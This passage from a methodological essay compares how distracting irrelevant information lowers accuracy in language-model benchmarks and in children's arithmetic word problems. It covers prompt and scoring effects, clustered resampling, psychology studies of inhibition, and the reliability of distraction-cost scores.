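Worked examples in the prompt can also change the result. If the examples need every number they give, the model may treat every number in the next problem as needed too. Shi and colleagues compared a prompt containing one example with a prompt containing four longer ones. The four examples raised accuracy on ordinary problems from 60.3% to 66.3% but slightly lowered it on variants that needed more than two steps, from 70.8% to 69.4%. Długosz and colleagues tried four other prompt formats on the eight models that had shown a significant change. For five of those models, the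 change was no longer significant with any of the four formats. A tester should use the same prompt for every version and repeat the test with at least one other prompt.

A prompt can affect how a model answers even without worked examples. Chatziveroglou and colleagues used none, and they noticed that some added sentences led models to write out their reasoning when they otherwise wouldn't have. The written reasoning could raise accuracy and hide part of the harm from distraction. Asking for written reasoning in every condition removes this difference.

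Temperature controls how much randomness there is in a model's choice of words. At 0 the model picks the most likely word each time, and at higher settings its answers vary more from one run to the next. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), the re-test of GSM-NoOp, used 0 where possible, but many reasoning models only allowed 1, where a single answer is weak evidence. Zheng and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and collected one answer per puzzle. They reported that GPT-5.4 failed one puzzle and then solved it after they had added five distractors, and they suggested that distractors can stimulate deeper thinking. The change could also be chance, and several answers to each version would show whether it was.

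Automatic scoring can make a model seem distracted when it isn't. The re-test took the last number in a response as the model's answer, as the original study had. Suppose a model answers the version about Leo with "Mira has 19 pencils, not counting Leo's 7." The last number is 7, so the program marks a correct answer wrong. The model is unlikely to add a number after its answer to the base problem, so this error lowers scores mainly on the variants, especially for models that explain why they ignored the distractor.

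A tester can ask for the answer in a fixed format, but models don't always follow it. Many responses in the MIT study didn't, so the researchers checked all 2,912 by hand. In larger tests, checking a random sample from each condition would show whether scoring errors are more common in some conditions than in others. Empty responses should have their own category. When Długosz and colleagues reworded the worked examples, Llama-3-8B gave many empty answers, which shows that it couldn't handle the format but provides little evidence about its arithmetic.

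### Copies of one template

A program can turn the pencil problem into 50 problems by changing the names and numbers, but these aren't 50 independent pieces of evidence. A model will pass nearly all of them or fail nearly all of them, depending on whether it understands that the pencils Mira gives away have to be subtracted.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives the standard formula for adjusting for similar results among problems made from the same template. The design effect is 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of copies per template and ρ measures how alike the results within a template are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the total number of problems by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent problems.

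The re-test of GSM-NoOp began with 1,000 questions, ten from each of 100 templates. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, and the 1,000 questions would be equivalent to about 182 independent ones. For a model that gets 80% right, the margin of error would be 5.8 points either way, compared with 2.5 points if all the questions were independent. Shi and colleagues' 4,000 variants came from 100 base problems, about 40 from each. With the same ρ, they would be equivalent to about 195 independent problems. At that ρ, 100 templates could never be equivalent to more than 200 independent questions, however many variants a tester made from each.

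For a distraction cost, the relevant ρ is how alike the losses are within a template, which may be lower than for the scores themselves. A tester doesn't have to guess it, because resampling by template takes it into account:

1. Put everything that comes from one template into a bundle, including all its versions, copies and repeated answers.
2. Draw as many bundles as there are templates, at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some bundles will come up twice or more and others not at all.
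3. Calculate the distraction cost from the bundles drawn.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the margin of error.

Długosz and colleagues did this 2,000 times for each model and prompt format, and also modelled each template's difficulty. The re-testers resampled their 100 templates for the same reason. Repeated answers need to stay in the bundle because 20 answers to one question are as closely related as 20 copies of it. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, resamples both kinds of group as whole units. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) instead describes a formula for clustered standard errors, which covers results that are anywhere from unrelated to identical.

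Neither method works well with very few templates. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 groups, below which the usual formulas make the results look more certain than they are. For small tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, including a model that represents the groups directly.

Distractor sentences can form groups too. If a tester adds a remark about shoe size to 100 different problems, the result may not apply to other irrelevant facts. Długosz and colleagues describe the same mistake in psychology, where Herbert Clark warned in 1973 that researchers were drawing conclusions about language in general from the few words they had used. Testers can avoid this mistake by writing many different distractors and accounting in the analysis for differences between distractors as well as between stories.

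### Sharing the items

Checking most of these controls requires seeing the items. The re-testers of GSM-NoOp and the Canadian researchers both had to work without the original materials, so differences between the old and new results could come from the items themselves.

Shi and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and the re-testers all published their test problems. A tester should also publish the prompts, the model versions and settings, and the models' full responses, so that others can rescore the responses with a different program.

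Future models may be trained on published test items. Levy and colleagues released the program that generates their questions along with the questions, so anyone can produce a new set by the same rules. A tester who writes stories by hand can get some of the same benefit by publishing half of them and keeping the other half private, with all six versions of a story in the same half. If a later model does much better on the published stories than on the private ones, it was probably trained on the published ones.

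## Who is distracted most, and why?

A well-controlled test measures how much a distractor lowers accuracy on average, but an average loss of 4 points could mean that every solver lost a little or that a few lost a lot. Psychologists have tried to identify the children who lose the most and to explain what those children lack. Their disagreements matter for testing models because a robustness score is only worth reporting if it adds information beyond an ordinary mathematics score.

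### Poor problem solvers

Passolunghi, Cornoldi and de Liberto (1999), in *Working memory and intrusions of irrelevant information*, screened 300 fourth graders in Milan and Trieste and followed 33 of them for two school years. Fifteen were poor at word problems, scoring in the bottom fifth on a standardised test. The other 18 scored between the 50th and 80th percentiles. The researchers matched the two groups for vocabulary, age and social background.

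The children heard 12 ordinary word problems, once each, and tried to recall the relevant information. In one problem, four good friends go to a pizzeria, and each has a pizza for 8,500 lire and a drink for 2,500 lire. The children had to work out the bill and the change from a 50,000-lire note. The researchers counted the prices, the number of friends, the note and the question as relevant. They counted the pizzeria and the fact that the friends were good friends as irrelevant. Overall, the poor solvers recalled fewer relevant details than the good solvers (30.1 against 39.9) and more irrelevant ones (9.0 against 5.2).

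Other tests suggested that the poor solvers had enough memory capacity but less control over what they held in it. In one, the children heard several sentences, judged whether each was true, and then had to recall only the last word of each. Both groups recalled about 14 words, but 3.6 of the poor solvers' words came from elsewhere in the sentences, compared with 1.1 of the good solvers' words. When the children simply repeated lists of words, the two groups did equally well.

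In another test, the children tapped the table whenever they heard an animal's name and again had to recall only the last word of each list. They mistakenly included animal names from earlier in the lists more often than other words. Passolunghi and colleagues argue that forgetfulness can't explain this, because tapping should have made the animal names easier to remember. They conclude that poor solvers have trouble suppressing information they have processed but no longer need.

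This doesn't show that irrelevant details lowered the poor solvers' scores. The researchers didn't compare the same problems with and without those details, and the poor solvers averaged only 2.5 correct out of 12 on problems that contained no unneeded numbers. The cause could also run the other way, since a child who doesn't understand how a problem works has no good way to decide which details to keep.

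To check this, the researchers had the children underline the relevant parts of six new problems. Both groups underlined nearly everything relevant. The poor solvers also underlined 31% of the irrelevant information and the good solvers 21%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But with groups this small, the margin of error is about 19 points either way, so the poor solvers could have been considerably worse at spotting what was irrelevant. The researchers accept that this might have contributed to the difference in recall.

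### Inattentive children

A better way to find out who is most distracted is to compare how much each group's performance drops when irrelevant information is added. In *The disturbing effect of irrelevant information on Arithmetic Problem Solving*, Marzocchi, Cornoldi and colleagues (2002) tested 20 fourth and fifth graders whose teachers rated them as inattentive and 20 others matched for IQ, gender and schooling. Four of the 12 problems contained only what was needed, four began with irrelevant information, and four ended with it. The inattentive children did as well as the others on the plain problems, but chose the right procedure less often when there was irrelevant information, whether it came at the beginning or the end.

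This result is closer to the ordinary meaning of "distractible", because the groups differed only when there was something to ignore. But results on only four plain problems are weak evidence that the two groups are equally good at arithmetic.

Marzocchi and colleagues compared the effects of irrelevant numbers and irrelevant words in a second experiment, with 19 inattentive children and 18 others. The inattentive children made more procedural errors than the others with both kinds of distraction, and the words disturbed them more than the numbers did.

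Different kinds of irrelevant information may distract children with different disorders. *Selective Effect of Inhibition of Literal or Numerical Irrelevant Information* (Fiorillo, Marzocchi and Passolunghi, 2005) compared children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), children with an arithmetic learning disorder, and children achieving at normal levels. Irrelevant words harmed problem solving more in the children with ADHD, while irrelevant numbers harmed it more in the children with the arithmetic disorder. The researchers suggest that extra words overload memory and that extra numbers prompt the wrong calculation.

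If that is right, there are at least two ways to be distractible, and a benchmark whose distractors all contain a number can detect only one of them. In the pencil problem, a tester could add "Her friend Leo has lots of pencils" in one version and "Her friend Leo has 7 pencils" in another. The first sentence contains no number to misuse, so if a solver loses accuracy on it, there must be another cause.

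### Doing badly and losing more

Weak readers do worse than strong ones on problems with irrelevant information, but they also do worse on problems without it. To show that weak readers are more distractible, a researcher has to find that irrelevant information hurts their performance more than it hurts strong readers' performance, which statisticians call an interaction.

*Cognitive and Linguistic Predictors of Mathematical Word Problems* (2016) followed 701 second graders from autumn to spring. Arithmetic, word-problem skill, language ability and working memory in the autumn predicted success in the spring on problems with and without irrelevant information. Non-verbal reasoning, the ability to find rules and patterns without words, predicted success only on problems with irrelevant information.

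That suggests ignoring information takes some extra reasoning. But a predictor can be significant for one kind of problem and just miss significance for the other even if it predicts scores on both almost equally well. Hickendorff tested this difference directly in the 444 Dutch pupils. Non-verbal reasoning predicted scores with and without the extra number about equally well (p = 0.19 for the difference), and so did working memory and two tests of reading. However, the extra number had no reliable effect on those pupils, so there was little distraction for any ability to explain.

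Wang (2016), in *Irrelevant Information and Person Effects of Word-Problem Performance*, studied 140 third and fifth graders at risk of difficulties in mathematics, using an item response model. Models of this kind estimate an ability for each pupil and a difficulty for each problem. In a simple version with a distractor,

log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty − cost of the distractor.

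The log-odds are 0 when the chance of success is 50% and 2 when it is about 88%. If a distractor lowers every pupil's log-odds by 0.5, a pupil with an 88% chance falls to 82% and one with a 50% chance falls to 38%. The second pupil's chance falls by twice as many percentage points, although both pupils are equally distractible in the model. To test whether some pupils are more distractible than others, a researcher lets the drop in log-odds differ between pupils and checks whether the model then fits better.

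In Wang's study, the position of the irrelevant information affected success even after controlling for arithmetic, reasoning, language, working memory and grade. Language comprehension also had an independent effect, but there were no significant interactions. Nguyen's thesis on geometric word problems reports a similar pattern. Irrelevant information lowered scores, while better working memory, reading comprehension and spatial ability raised them, but none of these abilities changed how much the irrelevant information lowered scores.

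These studies could have missed modest differences in how much distraction hurts different children, because such interactions are harder to detect than overall differences. Still, the evidence that distraction hurts some children more than others comes mainly from small groups chosen because they had trouble with attention or arithmetic. In the broader samples, the children who score low on problems with distracting information are mostly those who score low on everything.

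### Suppressing information or spotting it

Even among children whose scores drop a lot, it isn't clear whether they fail to notice that Leo's pencils don't count or notice and use the 7 anyway. Researchers who blame weak inhibition have the second failure in mind.

Houdé and Borst (2014), in *Measuring inhibitory control in children and adults*, make the general case for inhibition. Young children often think that the longer of two rows has more objects, even when the numbers are equal. On this account, they can count but have to suppress a rule, "longer means more", that usually works. Part of the evidence comes from negative priming. A child first judges two rows of equal number but different length, which requires suppressing the rule, and then two rows where the longer one does have more. If the child suppressed the rule on the first item, it should be harder to use on the second.

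Using every number in a word problem is also a rule that usually works. Jaffe (2024), in *Inhibition is Key*, argues that successful solvers inhibit the operations they associate with a problem's wording and work out how its quantities are related. Researchers could also use negative priming to test for suppression here. Some children would first solve the version where Leo's 7 pencils don't count, and others the version with the rain. Both groups would then solve a problem that asks how many pencils two friends have together. If the first group had suppressed Leo's pencils, they should take longer on this problem than the second group.

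Measurements of children's inhibition have given the theory little support. Lee and Lee, in *Inhibition and mathematical performance*, describe the reported links between inhibition and mathematics as weak and inconsistent. Ng (2019), in *Inhibition and math problem solving in the primary school years*, tested four possible reasons for the inconsistency: irrelevant information in the problems, the kind of inhibition measured, the pupils' age, and whether researchers compared groups or individuals. In three studies, none of these factors made a link appear.

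The first study gave 134 eleven-year-olds problems containing zero, one or three pieces of irrelevant information, either numbers or words. Only the numbers hurt performance, and one hurt it as much as three. If each extra number took up some of a child's limited memory, three should have been worse than one. The result fits better with the idea that a child either realises that some numbers don't belong or doesn't. Language models in GSM-DC, by contrast, did worse with more distractors.

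In all three studies, problem solving was linked to what Ng calls relevancy identification, the ability to pick out the irrelevant information in a word problem. In the third, irrelevant numbers hurt the performance of pupils with poor and average mathematical ability about equally. Children may therefore need only to spot irrelevant information, not to suppress it. But picking out the irrelevant part of a word problem takes much of the same reading and reasoning as solving it, so the two tests would correlate even if spotting irrelevant information weren't a distinct skill.

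Part of the dispute may be about the word "inhibition". Friedman and Miyake argued in 2004 that it covers several abilities: stopping a habitual response, ignoring distracting material while doing a task, and resisting interference from earlier material that no longer matters. Among the adults they tested, the first two were closely related, but neither was related to the third. In a word problem, a child might need the first to avoid subtracting just because the word "gives" appears, the second to leave out Leo's 7, and the third to forget a number from the previous problem.

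Ng's first study measured the first and third kinds. If the first two go together, its test of habitual responses should also have measured much of the ability to ignore distractors, which makes the lack of a link harder to explain away. The third kind is closest to what the Italian children needed to report only the last word of each sentence. Passolunghi and colleagues found a clear difference on that task, but they compared the bottom fifth with above-average pupils, and a weak relationship is easier to see in that comparison than across a whole class.

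In *Visual distraction, inhibitory control, and children's math performance*, Lee, Lemaire and colleagues (2026) gave 321 third graders in Hong Kong an arithmetic estimation task and inhibition tasks that included visual distractors. Distractors hurt performance on both kinds of task. Researchers usually measure inhibition as the difference between a child's results with and without distractors. Some of these differences in response time correlated with the mathematics scores.

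Like the older adults, a child who is slow at everything will tend to have a large difference. Lee and colleagues therefore analysed which conditions of the inhibition tasks produced the correlations. They concluded that inhibition did not explain the differences in mathematics. The correlations seemed to come from things that both kinds of task require, such as problem-solving skill, engagement with the task and efficiency in applying rules. The study used estimation tasks, so it doesn't show how children deal with word problems like the one about Leo's pencils. It shows that the measured effect of distraction can correlate with mathematics without reflecting a distinct ability to resist distraction.

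### One ability or another name for two

Hickendorff's data allow a rough test of whether problems with extra numbers measure anything new. Across the 444 pupils, scores on one-step problems with and without the extra number had a correlation of 0.867. Because every test contains some random error, even two tests of exactly the same ability shouldn't correlate perfectly. The reliabilities of these two (Cronbach's alpha) were 0.81 and 0.82, which puts the expected ceiling at about √(0.81 × 0.82) = 0.82. The actual correlation was slightly higher, which can happen because alpha tends to underestimate reliability. Scores on the plain word problems also had a correlation of 0.867 with scores on the same kind of sums presented without a story.

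These pupils came from four grades, and older children do better on everything, which raises all the correlations. Even so, the extra number hardly changed who did well. Distractors can still lower scores. If every pupil lost exactly 10 points, the correlation would be perfect, and the test would show a real effect of distractors but no differences in distractibility.

To show that resistance to distraction is a separate ability, researchers would need to measure the distraction cost on two different kinds of material, such as arithmetic stories and logic puzzles. People who lose a lot on one should also lose a lot on the other, and ordinary accuracy shouldn't explain why. Here are two invented sets of results:

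| Correlation | Separate ability | Ordinary skill |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in stories with cost in puzzles | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Each cost with accuracy on plain problems | −0.10 | −0.70 |
| Cost in stories with cost in puzzles, among people with equal plain accuracy | 0.49 | 0.02 |

The last row uses the standard formula for partial correlation. If the two losses from distraction correlate at c, and each correlates at r with plain accuracy, their correlation after controlling for plain accuracy is (c − r²) / (1 − r²). In the second column, that is (0.50 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 0.02, so the two losses correlate almost entirely because weaker solvers lose more on both. Researchers should do the same calculation for reading, and measure plain accuracy on problems not used to calculate the losses, so that the same lucky answers don't affect both numbers.

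A third possibility is that the effects of different distractors don't correlate at all. This could mean that the measurements are too noisy, or that someone who resists one kind of distractor isn't especially likely to resist another. The contrast between children with ADHD and children with an arithmetic disorder points to the second explanation, at least for words and numbers. If that explanation is right, a single robustness score would average largely unrelated abilities.

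### What counts as a person

These methods need a population of solvers, and it isn't obvious what counts as an individual solver among language models. It could be a model, a model with a particular prompt, or a single run of one model.

Single runs of a model are the worst choice to stand in for individual people. Suppose a tester runs one model 100 times on plain problems and 100 times on the distracting variants, then pairs the scores as if they came from 100 people. Runs of the same model differ only by chance, so the correlation between the two sets of scores will be close to zero. The tester might conclude that resisting distraction has nothing to do with mathematical skill, but the data come from only one model. Repeated runs show how precisely the tester has measured that model.

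A prompt is more like the instructions given to a participant. When Shi and colleagues told code-davinci-002 that it could ignore irrelevant information, it recovered about a quarter of the performance it had lost to distraction, although the model itself had not changed. A tester comparing models should therefore give them all the same prompts and treat the prompts as experimental conditions. The exception is a finished product with fixed instructions, because people use the model and its prompt together.

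That leaves the model, with its settings fixed, as the closest equivalent to a person. But many models are closely related. Sun and colleagues tested a vision model, Qwen2.5-VL, and five reasoning models built on it. These six share much of their training, so they provide less information than six unrelated models would. Researchers can group models by family in their analysis, as they would group problems made from one template.

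### What predicts a model's loss

Results from the benchmarks covered so far don't show a consistent relationship between accuracy on plain problems and distraction cost. In Zheng and colleagues' logic puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Qwen3-32B on the plain puzzles and also lost far less to distractors, which suggests that better models lose less. The smaller models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested on GSM-NoOp suggest something different:

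| Model | Accuracy on original problems (%) | Points lost | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 87.3 | 57.9 | 34% |
| Llama3-8B | 76.0 | 57.4 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.5 | 28.3 | 36% |
| Gemma-2B | 12.1 | 7.4 | 39% |

The two more accurate models lost far more points of accuracy than the other two, but three of the four models kept about the same share of their accuracy. Llama3-8B kept a somewhat smaller share.

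The clearest evidence that accuracy on plain problems doesn't determine how much distractors hurt a model comes from the copies of Llama-3.2-1B that Yang and colleagues trained for GSM-DC. The copy trained without distractors and the copy trained with many of them were equally accurate on plain problems, but the first lost more than ten times as many points to distractors. If two children matched on plain problems and differed this much on distracted ones, that would be strong evidence that a child can be good at solving problems without being good at ignoring distractors. For the two copies, the evidence covers only the kind of distractor that the training program generated.

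The effect of a model's size on how easily it is distracted is hard to separate from the effect of its accuracy. GPT-4o lost less accuracy on GSM-NoOp than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, but it was probably also better at the original problems. A fair test would compare models of different sizes that have similar accuracy on the original problems.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning training makes models less distractible. When Chatziveroglou and colleagues added long documents to school problems, the reasoning model o1-preview lost far less accuracy than GPT-4o. OpenAI trained these two models differently in many ways, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. Sun and colleagues made a closer comparison by testing reasoning models against the models they were built on, and the reasoning models lost more accuracy to irrelevant details in pictures. If reasoning training helps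 with long documents and hurts with pictures, one overall robustness score would hide both effects.

A study to answer these questions would give many models the same problems, both plain and with several kinds of distractor added. It would then fit an item response model that estimates each model's ability and its susceptibility to each kind of distractor. The study could then compare susceptibility across kinds, as in the table of invented correlations. It would need far more models than most distraction benchmarks include. With 10 unrelated models, a measured correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true value from about −0.19 to 0.86. With 100, the range is 0.34 to 0.63.

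## How should the cost of distraction be scored?

After collecting thousands of right and wrong answers, a tester has to summarize them in a few numbers. Researchers use several formulas for this, and the choice of formula can change which model appears more robust on the same answers.

### Five scores for the same answers

Let p₀ be the share of control problems that a model solves and p₁ the share of variants it solves. Shi and colleagues reported p₁ as "micro accuracy". They also reported a stricter score, "macro accuracy", which is the share of base problems for which the model solves every variant in the test. "All-variants score" is a clearer name for the second, because "macro" usually means an average of group averages. Shi and colleagues also divided both scores by p₀ to get normalised accuracies. A tester can instead report the raw difference between p₀ and p₁, or the difference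 in log-odds, the scale that item response models use.

Here are the scores for Shi and colleagues' two models on GSM-IC, with the least-to-most prompt that has a model break a problem into smaller questions:

| Score | Formula | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | p₀ | 94.0% | 81.0% |
| Average accuracy on variants | p₁ | 77.5% | 76.3% |
| All-variants score | base problems with every variant solved ÷ all base problems | 18.0% | 5.0% |
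| Normalised accuracy | p₁ ÷ p₀ | 82.4% | 94.2% |
| Raw difference | p₀ − p₁ | 16.5 points | 4.7 points |
| Difference in log-odds | ln(p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)) − ln(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) | 1.51 | 0.28 |

Text-davinci-003 looks much more robust on the last three rows, but code-davinci-002 solved more than three times as many base problems under every variant. The two models were almost tied on the average variant.

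Much of text-davinci-003's advantage comes from its lower accuracy on the base problems. If it had solved only 77% of them and still solved as many variants as it did, its normalised accuracy would have risen from 94.2% to 99.1%. A model can therefore raise this score by getting worse at the base problems. Code-davinci-002's 94% is probably also too high, because the researchers chose base problems that suited it.

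The right way to compare p₀ with p₁ depends partly on what a distractor does. Normalised accuracy makes sense if a distractor spoils a fixed fraction of the problems that a model would otherwise solve. Log-odds make sense if a distractor makes every problem harder by the same amount. The raw difference requires no assumption about how distractors work. It is the number of extra mistakes per hundred problems, which is what a user would notice, but it is a poor way to compare strong and weak models because a strong model has more correct answers to lose.

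A small model that is already close to guessing can't lose many points, however much a change in wording affects it. This may affect a result in *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), which tested 23 models on questions reworded without a change of meaning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, larger models lost more accuracy (a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss). The paper takes this as a sign that larger models are less robust on that test.

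### Ceilings and floors

The choice of score matters most when a model is nearly perfect. In Zheng and colleagues' logic puzzles, adding 20 distractor rules lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 26.3 for Qwen3-32B. But Gemini's mistakes rose from 2 to 7 in 576 puzzles, and its log-odds of a correct answer fell by about 1.3, compared with 1.2 for Qwen. On that scale, the distractors made the puzzles harder for both models by about the same amount.

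Gemini's figure is based on nine mistakes and has a margin of error of about ±1.6, so the true loss could be zero or more than twice Qwen's. A test that a model nearly always passes can show that its loss from distraction is small in points, but not much about how that loss compares with another model's in log-odds.

Log-odds are also unusable at 100% accuracy, where they are infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to both the number of successes and the number of mistakes. But then a perfect score has log-odds of 5.3 on 100 problems and 7.6 on 1,000, so the result partly depends on the length of the test. Using harder control problems is a better fix.

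A low starting score, by contrast, can make the loss look too small because the model has little room to fall, but it may not explain every small loss. The smallest loss in *DAGGER* is 3.2 points, for Qwen 2.5 7B, which fell from 26.4% to 23.2% on one of the two sets of Bangla problems. The paper attributes this small loss to the low starting score. But Gemma 3 4B, prompted to write its solutions as graphs, started at 24.8% on the same problems and fell to 9.9%, so Qwen had room to fall further.

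### How many variants?

The all-variants score depends heavily on how many variants each base problem has. Suppose a model solves 95% of variants and its mistakes are independent. With 4 variants per base problem, its all-variants score will be 0.95⁴, or 81%. With 10 it will be 60%, and with 40, roughly the number in Shi and colleagues' sample, it will be about 13%. Benchmarks with different numbers of variants per base problem therefore can't be compared on this score.

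The score is informative because a model's mistakes aren't independent. If they were, a model that solved 77.5% of variants would have almost no chance of solving 40 in a row. Code-davinci-002 did so for 18 of the 100 base problems, so its mistakes must have been concentrated on the others. Text-davinci-003 made about as many mistakes, but they were spread over more base problems. Someone who wanted to know which problems are safe from distraction would learn more from this score than from the averages.

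A tester can keep that information and remove the dependence on the number of variants by scoring each base problem as the chance that k of its variants, drawn at random, were all solved. If a model solved c of the n variants, that chance is C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A model that solved 38 of 40 variants gets no credit under the all-variants rule but 81% with k = 4. Averaging over the base problems gives a score that means much the same whether a benchmark has 10 variants per problem or 500.

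### Being right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues at Google used the same formula for repeated answers. They collected six answers to each question and calculated the chance that four drawn at random would all be right. One mistake in six cuts that chance from 1 to C(5, 4) ÷ C(6, 4) = 5 ÷ 15, or a third. They then multiplied the results for the four related questions in each set, so a set's score is the chance that all 16 answers are right.

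| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models averaged 85.8% on the score in the last column. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points when every answer has to be right.

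Simple multiplication explains most of that widening. Gemini 4 Carbon answered the same question correctly four times in a row in 93.8% of cases. Four unrelated questions of that difficulty would give a score of 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, and its actual score was 80.5%. So when the model failed one question in a set, it was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others, although the questions differed only in details such as names and layout. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

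People might not score 100% either. The human raters, who had one attempt and no calculator, correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final benchmark. That figure is inflated because the researchers had dropped questions that fewer than three of four raters solved. Someone with an independent 90.8% chance on each of four questions would get all four right 68% of the time. The raters were not given the related questions and answered each original question only once, so there is no human figure to compare with 85.8%.

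A distraction benchmark that uses this kind of score has to apply it to the control problems too. If a model gets each control problem right 98% of the time and each variant 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, it will get 16 in a row right 72% of the time on controls and 44% on variants. The gap grows from 3 points to 28. The larger number may be the right one for a company that runs a model thousands of times a day, but it gives no more evidence about distraction than the smaller one.

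### Twenty tries

Repeated sampling can also make a model look better than it is. Shi and colleagues found at least one right answer among 20 for 99.7% of variants. A model with only a 25% chance of being right on each try would reach the same figure over 20 independent tries, since 1 − 0.75²⁰ is about 99.7%. With a prompt that contained no solved example, code-davinci-002 got 29.0% of the variants right in a single answer, but 20 tries included a right answer for 96.5% of them.

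Taking the most common of the 20 answers is fairer, because it doesn't require knowing which answer is right. With least-to-most prompting, this vote raised accuracy on the variants from 77.5% to 93.4%, but the model still answered every variant correctly for only 45% of base problems. Voting removes occasional slips, so the remaining mistakes are ones the model makes more often than it gives the right answer.

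*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which tests models on paraphrases, distinguishes maximum, expected and reliable capability. Readers can calculate all three if testers publish how many answers they collected for each problem in each condition and how many were right.

### Why differences are noisy

A distraction cost is a difference between two scores, and differences are harder to measure than the scores themselves. Psychologists describe the problem in terms of reliability, the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from real differences between the people tested and not from chance. Suppose a group takes a plain test and a test with distractors, and a researcher scales both so that the scores have a variance of 1. Call the average reliability of the tests R and the correlation between them r. The reliability of the difference follows in four steps:

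1. Chance contributes 1 minus the reliability to each test's variance. Chance errors on separate tests don't cancel when the researcher subtracts, so their variances add up to 2 − 2R.
2. The variance of the difference as a whole is 1 + 1 − 2r, or 2 − 2r.
3. The part that reflects real differences between people is what remains after taking away the noise: (2 − 2r) − (2 − 2R) = 2R − 2r.
4. Dividing the real part by the whole gives (R − r) ÷ (1 − r).

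If the two tests have an average reliability of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.8, the difference between their scores has a reliability of (0.9 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. Half of the variation in distraction cost is then noise, even though both tests are reliable. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of what the tests share, which is mainly real ability, but keeps the noise from both.

Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, gives an equivalent formula and points out that differences aren't always unreliable. If the correlation in the example were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the reliability would be 0.8. For distraction tests the correlation is likely to be high, since the two tests contain the same kind of problem. In the extreme case of Hickendorff's Dutch pupils, the correlation between scores with and without the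 extra number was higher than the tests' own reliabilities, so the formula gives a negative number, which in practice means a reliability of about zero.

### The reliability paradox

The same thing happens with some of the best-established effects in psychology. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, had students do seven standard tasks twice, three weeks apart. In the flanker task, participants reported the direction of an arrow between other arrows that pointed the same way or the opposite way. Their response times were fairly consistent from one session to the next, with reliabilities of 0.74 when the arrows agreed and 0.66 when they didn't. The extra time they took when the arrows disagreed had a reliability of only 0.40, and 0.57 in a second group. *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents* found a sharper contrast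 in the Stroop task, where people name the ink colour of a word that spells another colour. Reliability was 0.91 to 0.93 for the times and 0.02 to 0.25 for the cost scores.

These effects are robust in the sense that nearly every group shows them. Hedge and colleagues argue that this is why they distinguish poorly between individuals. Experimenters prefer tasks on which everyone slows down by a similar amount, which leaves little to rank people by. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, adds that noise makes it harder both to rank people and to detect the average effect, while real differences between people make ranking easier but the average effect harder to detect.

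A test can measure the average loss from distraction well and still rank models unreliably. Suppose ten models truly lose around 10 points each to a set of distractors, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between models, and the test measures each loss with a standard error of 3 points, as a few hundred problems might. The average loss is clear, because its standard error is about 1 point. But the reliability of the ranking is 1.5² ÷ (1.5² + 3²), or 0.2, and a fresh set of problems would put the models in a very different order. Raising the reliability to 0.8 would take 16 times as many base problems, since more copies of the same templates add little. This problem matters much less when models differ enormously, as they did on GSM-NoOp, where losses ran from 17.5 to 65.7 points.

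Unreliable cost scores also make correlations look weaker than they are. If distraction costs on stories and on logic puzzles truly correlate at 0.5, and each has a reliability of 0.5, the expected observed correlation is 0.25. Hedge and colleagues calculate that detecting it would then take 123 people instead of 29. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* extends the warning to comparisons between groups, which would include comparing reasoning models with standard ones.

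The subtraction is still needed, because a solver who does well on variants may simply be good at the problems. Better distractors may make the score more reliable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes versions of the flanker and similar tasks that push people to process the conflicting information, and these gave reliable individual differences in fewer than 100 trials per task. The equivalent for models would be to favour distractors that only some models resist over those that every model ignores, and to choose them using a separate group of models.

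### Time and tokens

A distractor can slow people down without making them less accurate, and the people it slows most aren't necessarily the ones who make the most extra errors. Among the students in Hedge and colleagues' study, the extra time and extra errors caused by conflicting arrows had a correlation of only 0.29. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to response time is the number of tokens it writes before it answers.

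*DAGGER* reports that a reasoning model used about 3,100 tokens per problem and standard models about 600. This is the price of reasoning, not of distraction, because the averages cover plain problems as well as variants. The distraction cost appears only when one model's answers to both are compared. These are the results for the larger of the two problem sets:

| Model | Accuracy, plain → distractors | Tokens, plain → distractors |
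|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 53.7% → 13.0% | 336 → 710 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 54.7% → 26.9% | 349 → 399 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72.3% → 48.7% | 518 → 612 |
| Qwen 3-8B (reasoning) | 81.1% → 66.9% | 1,802 → 3,534 |

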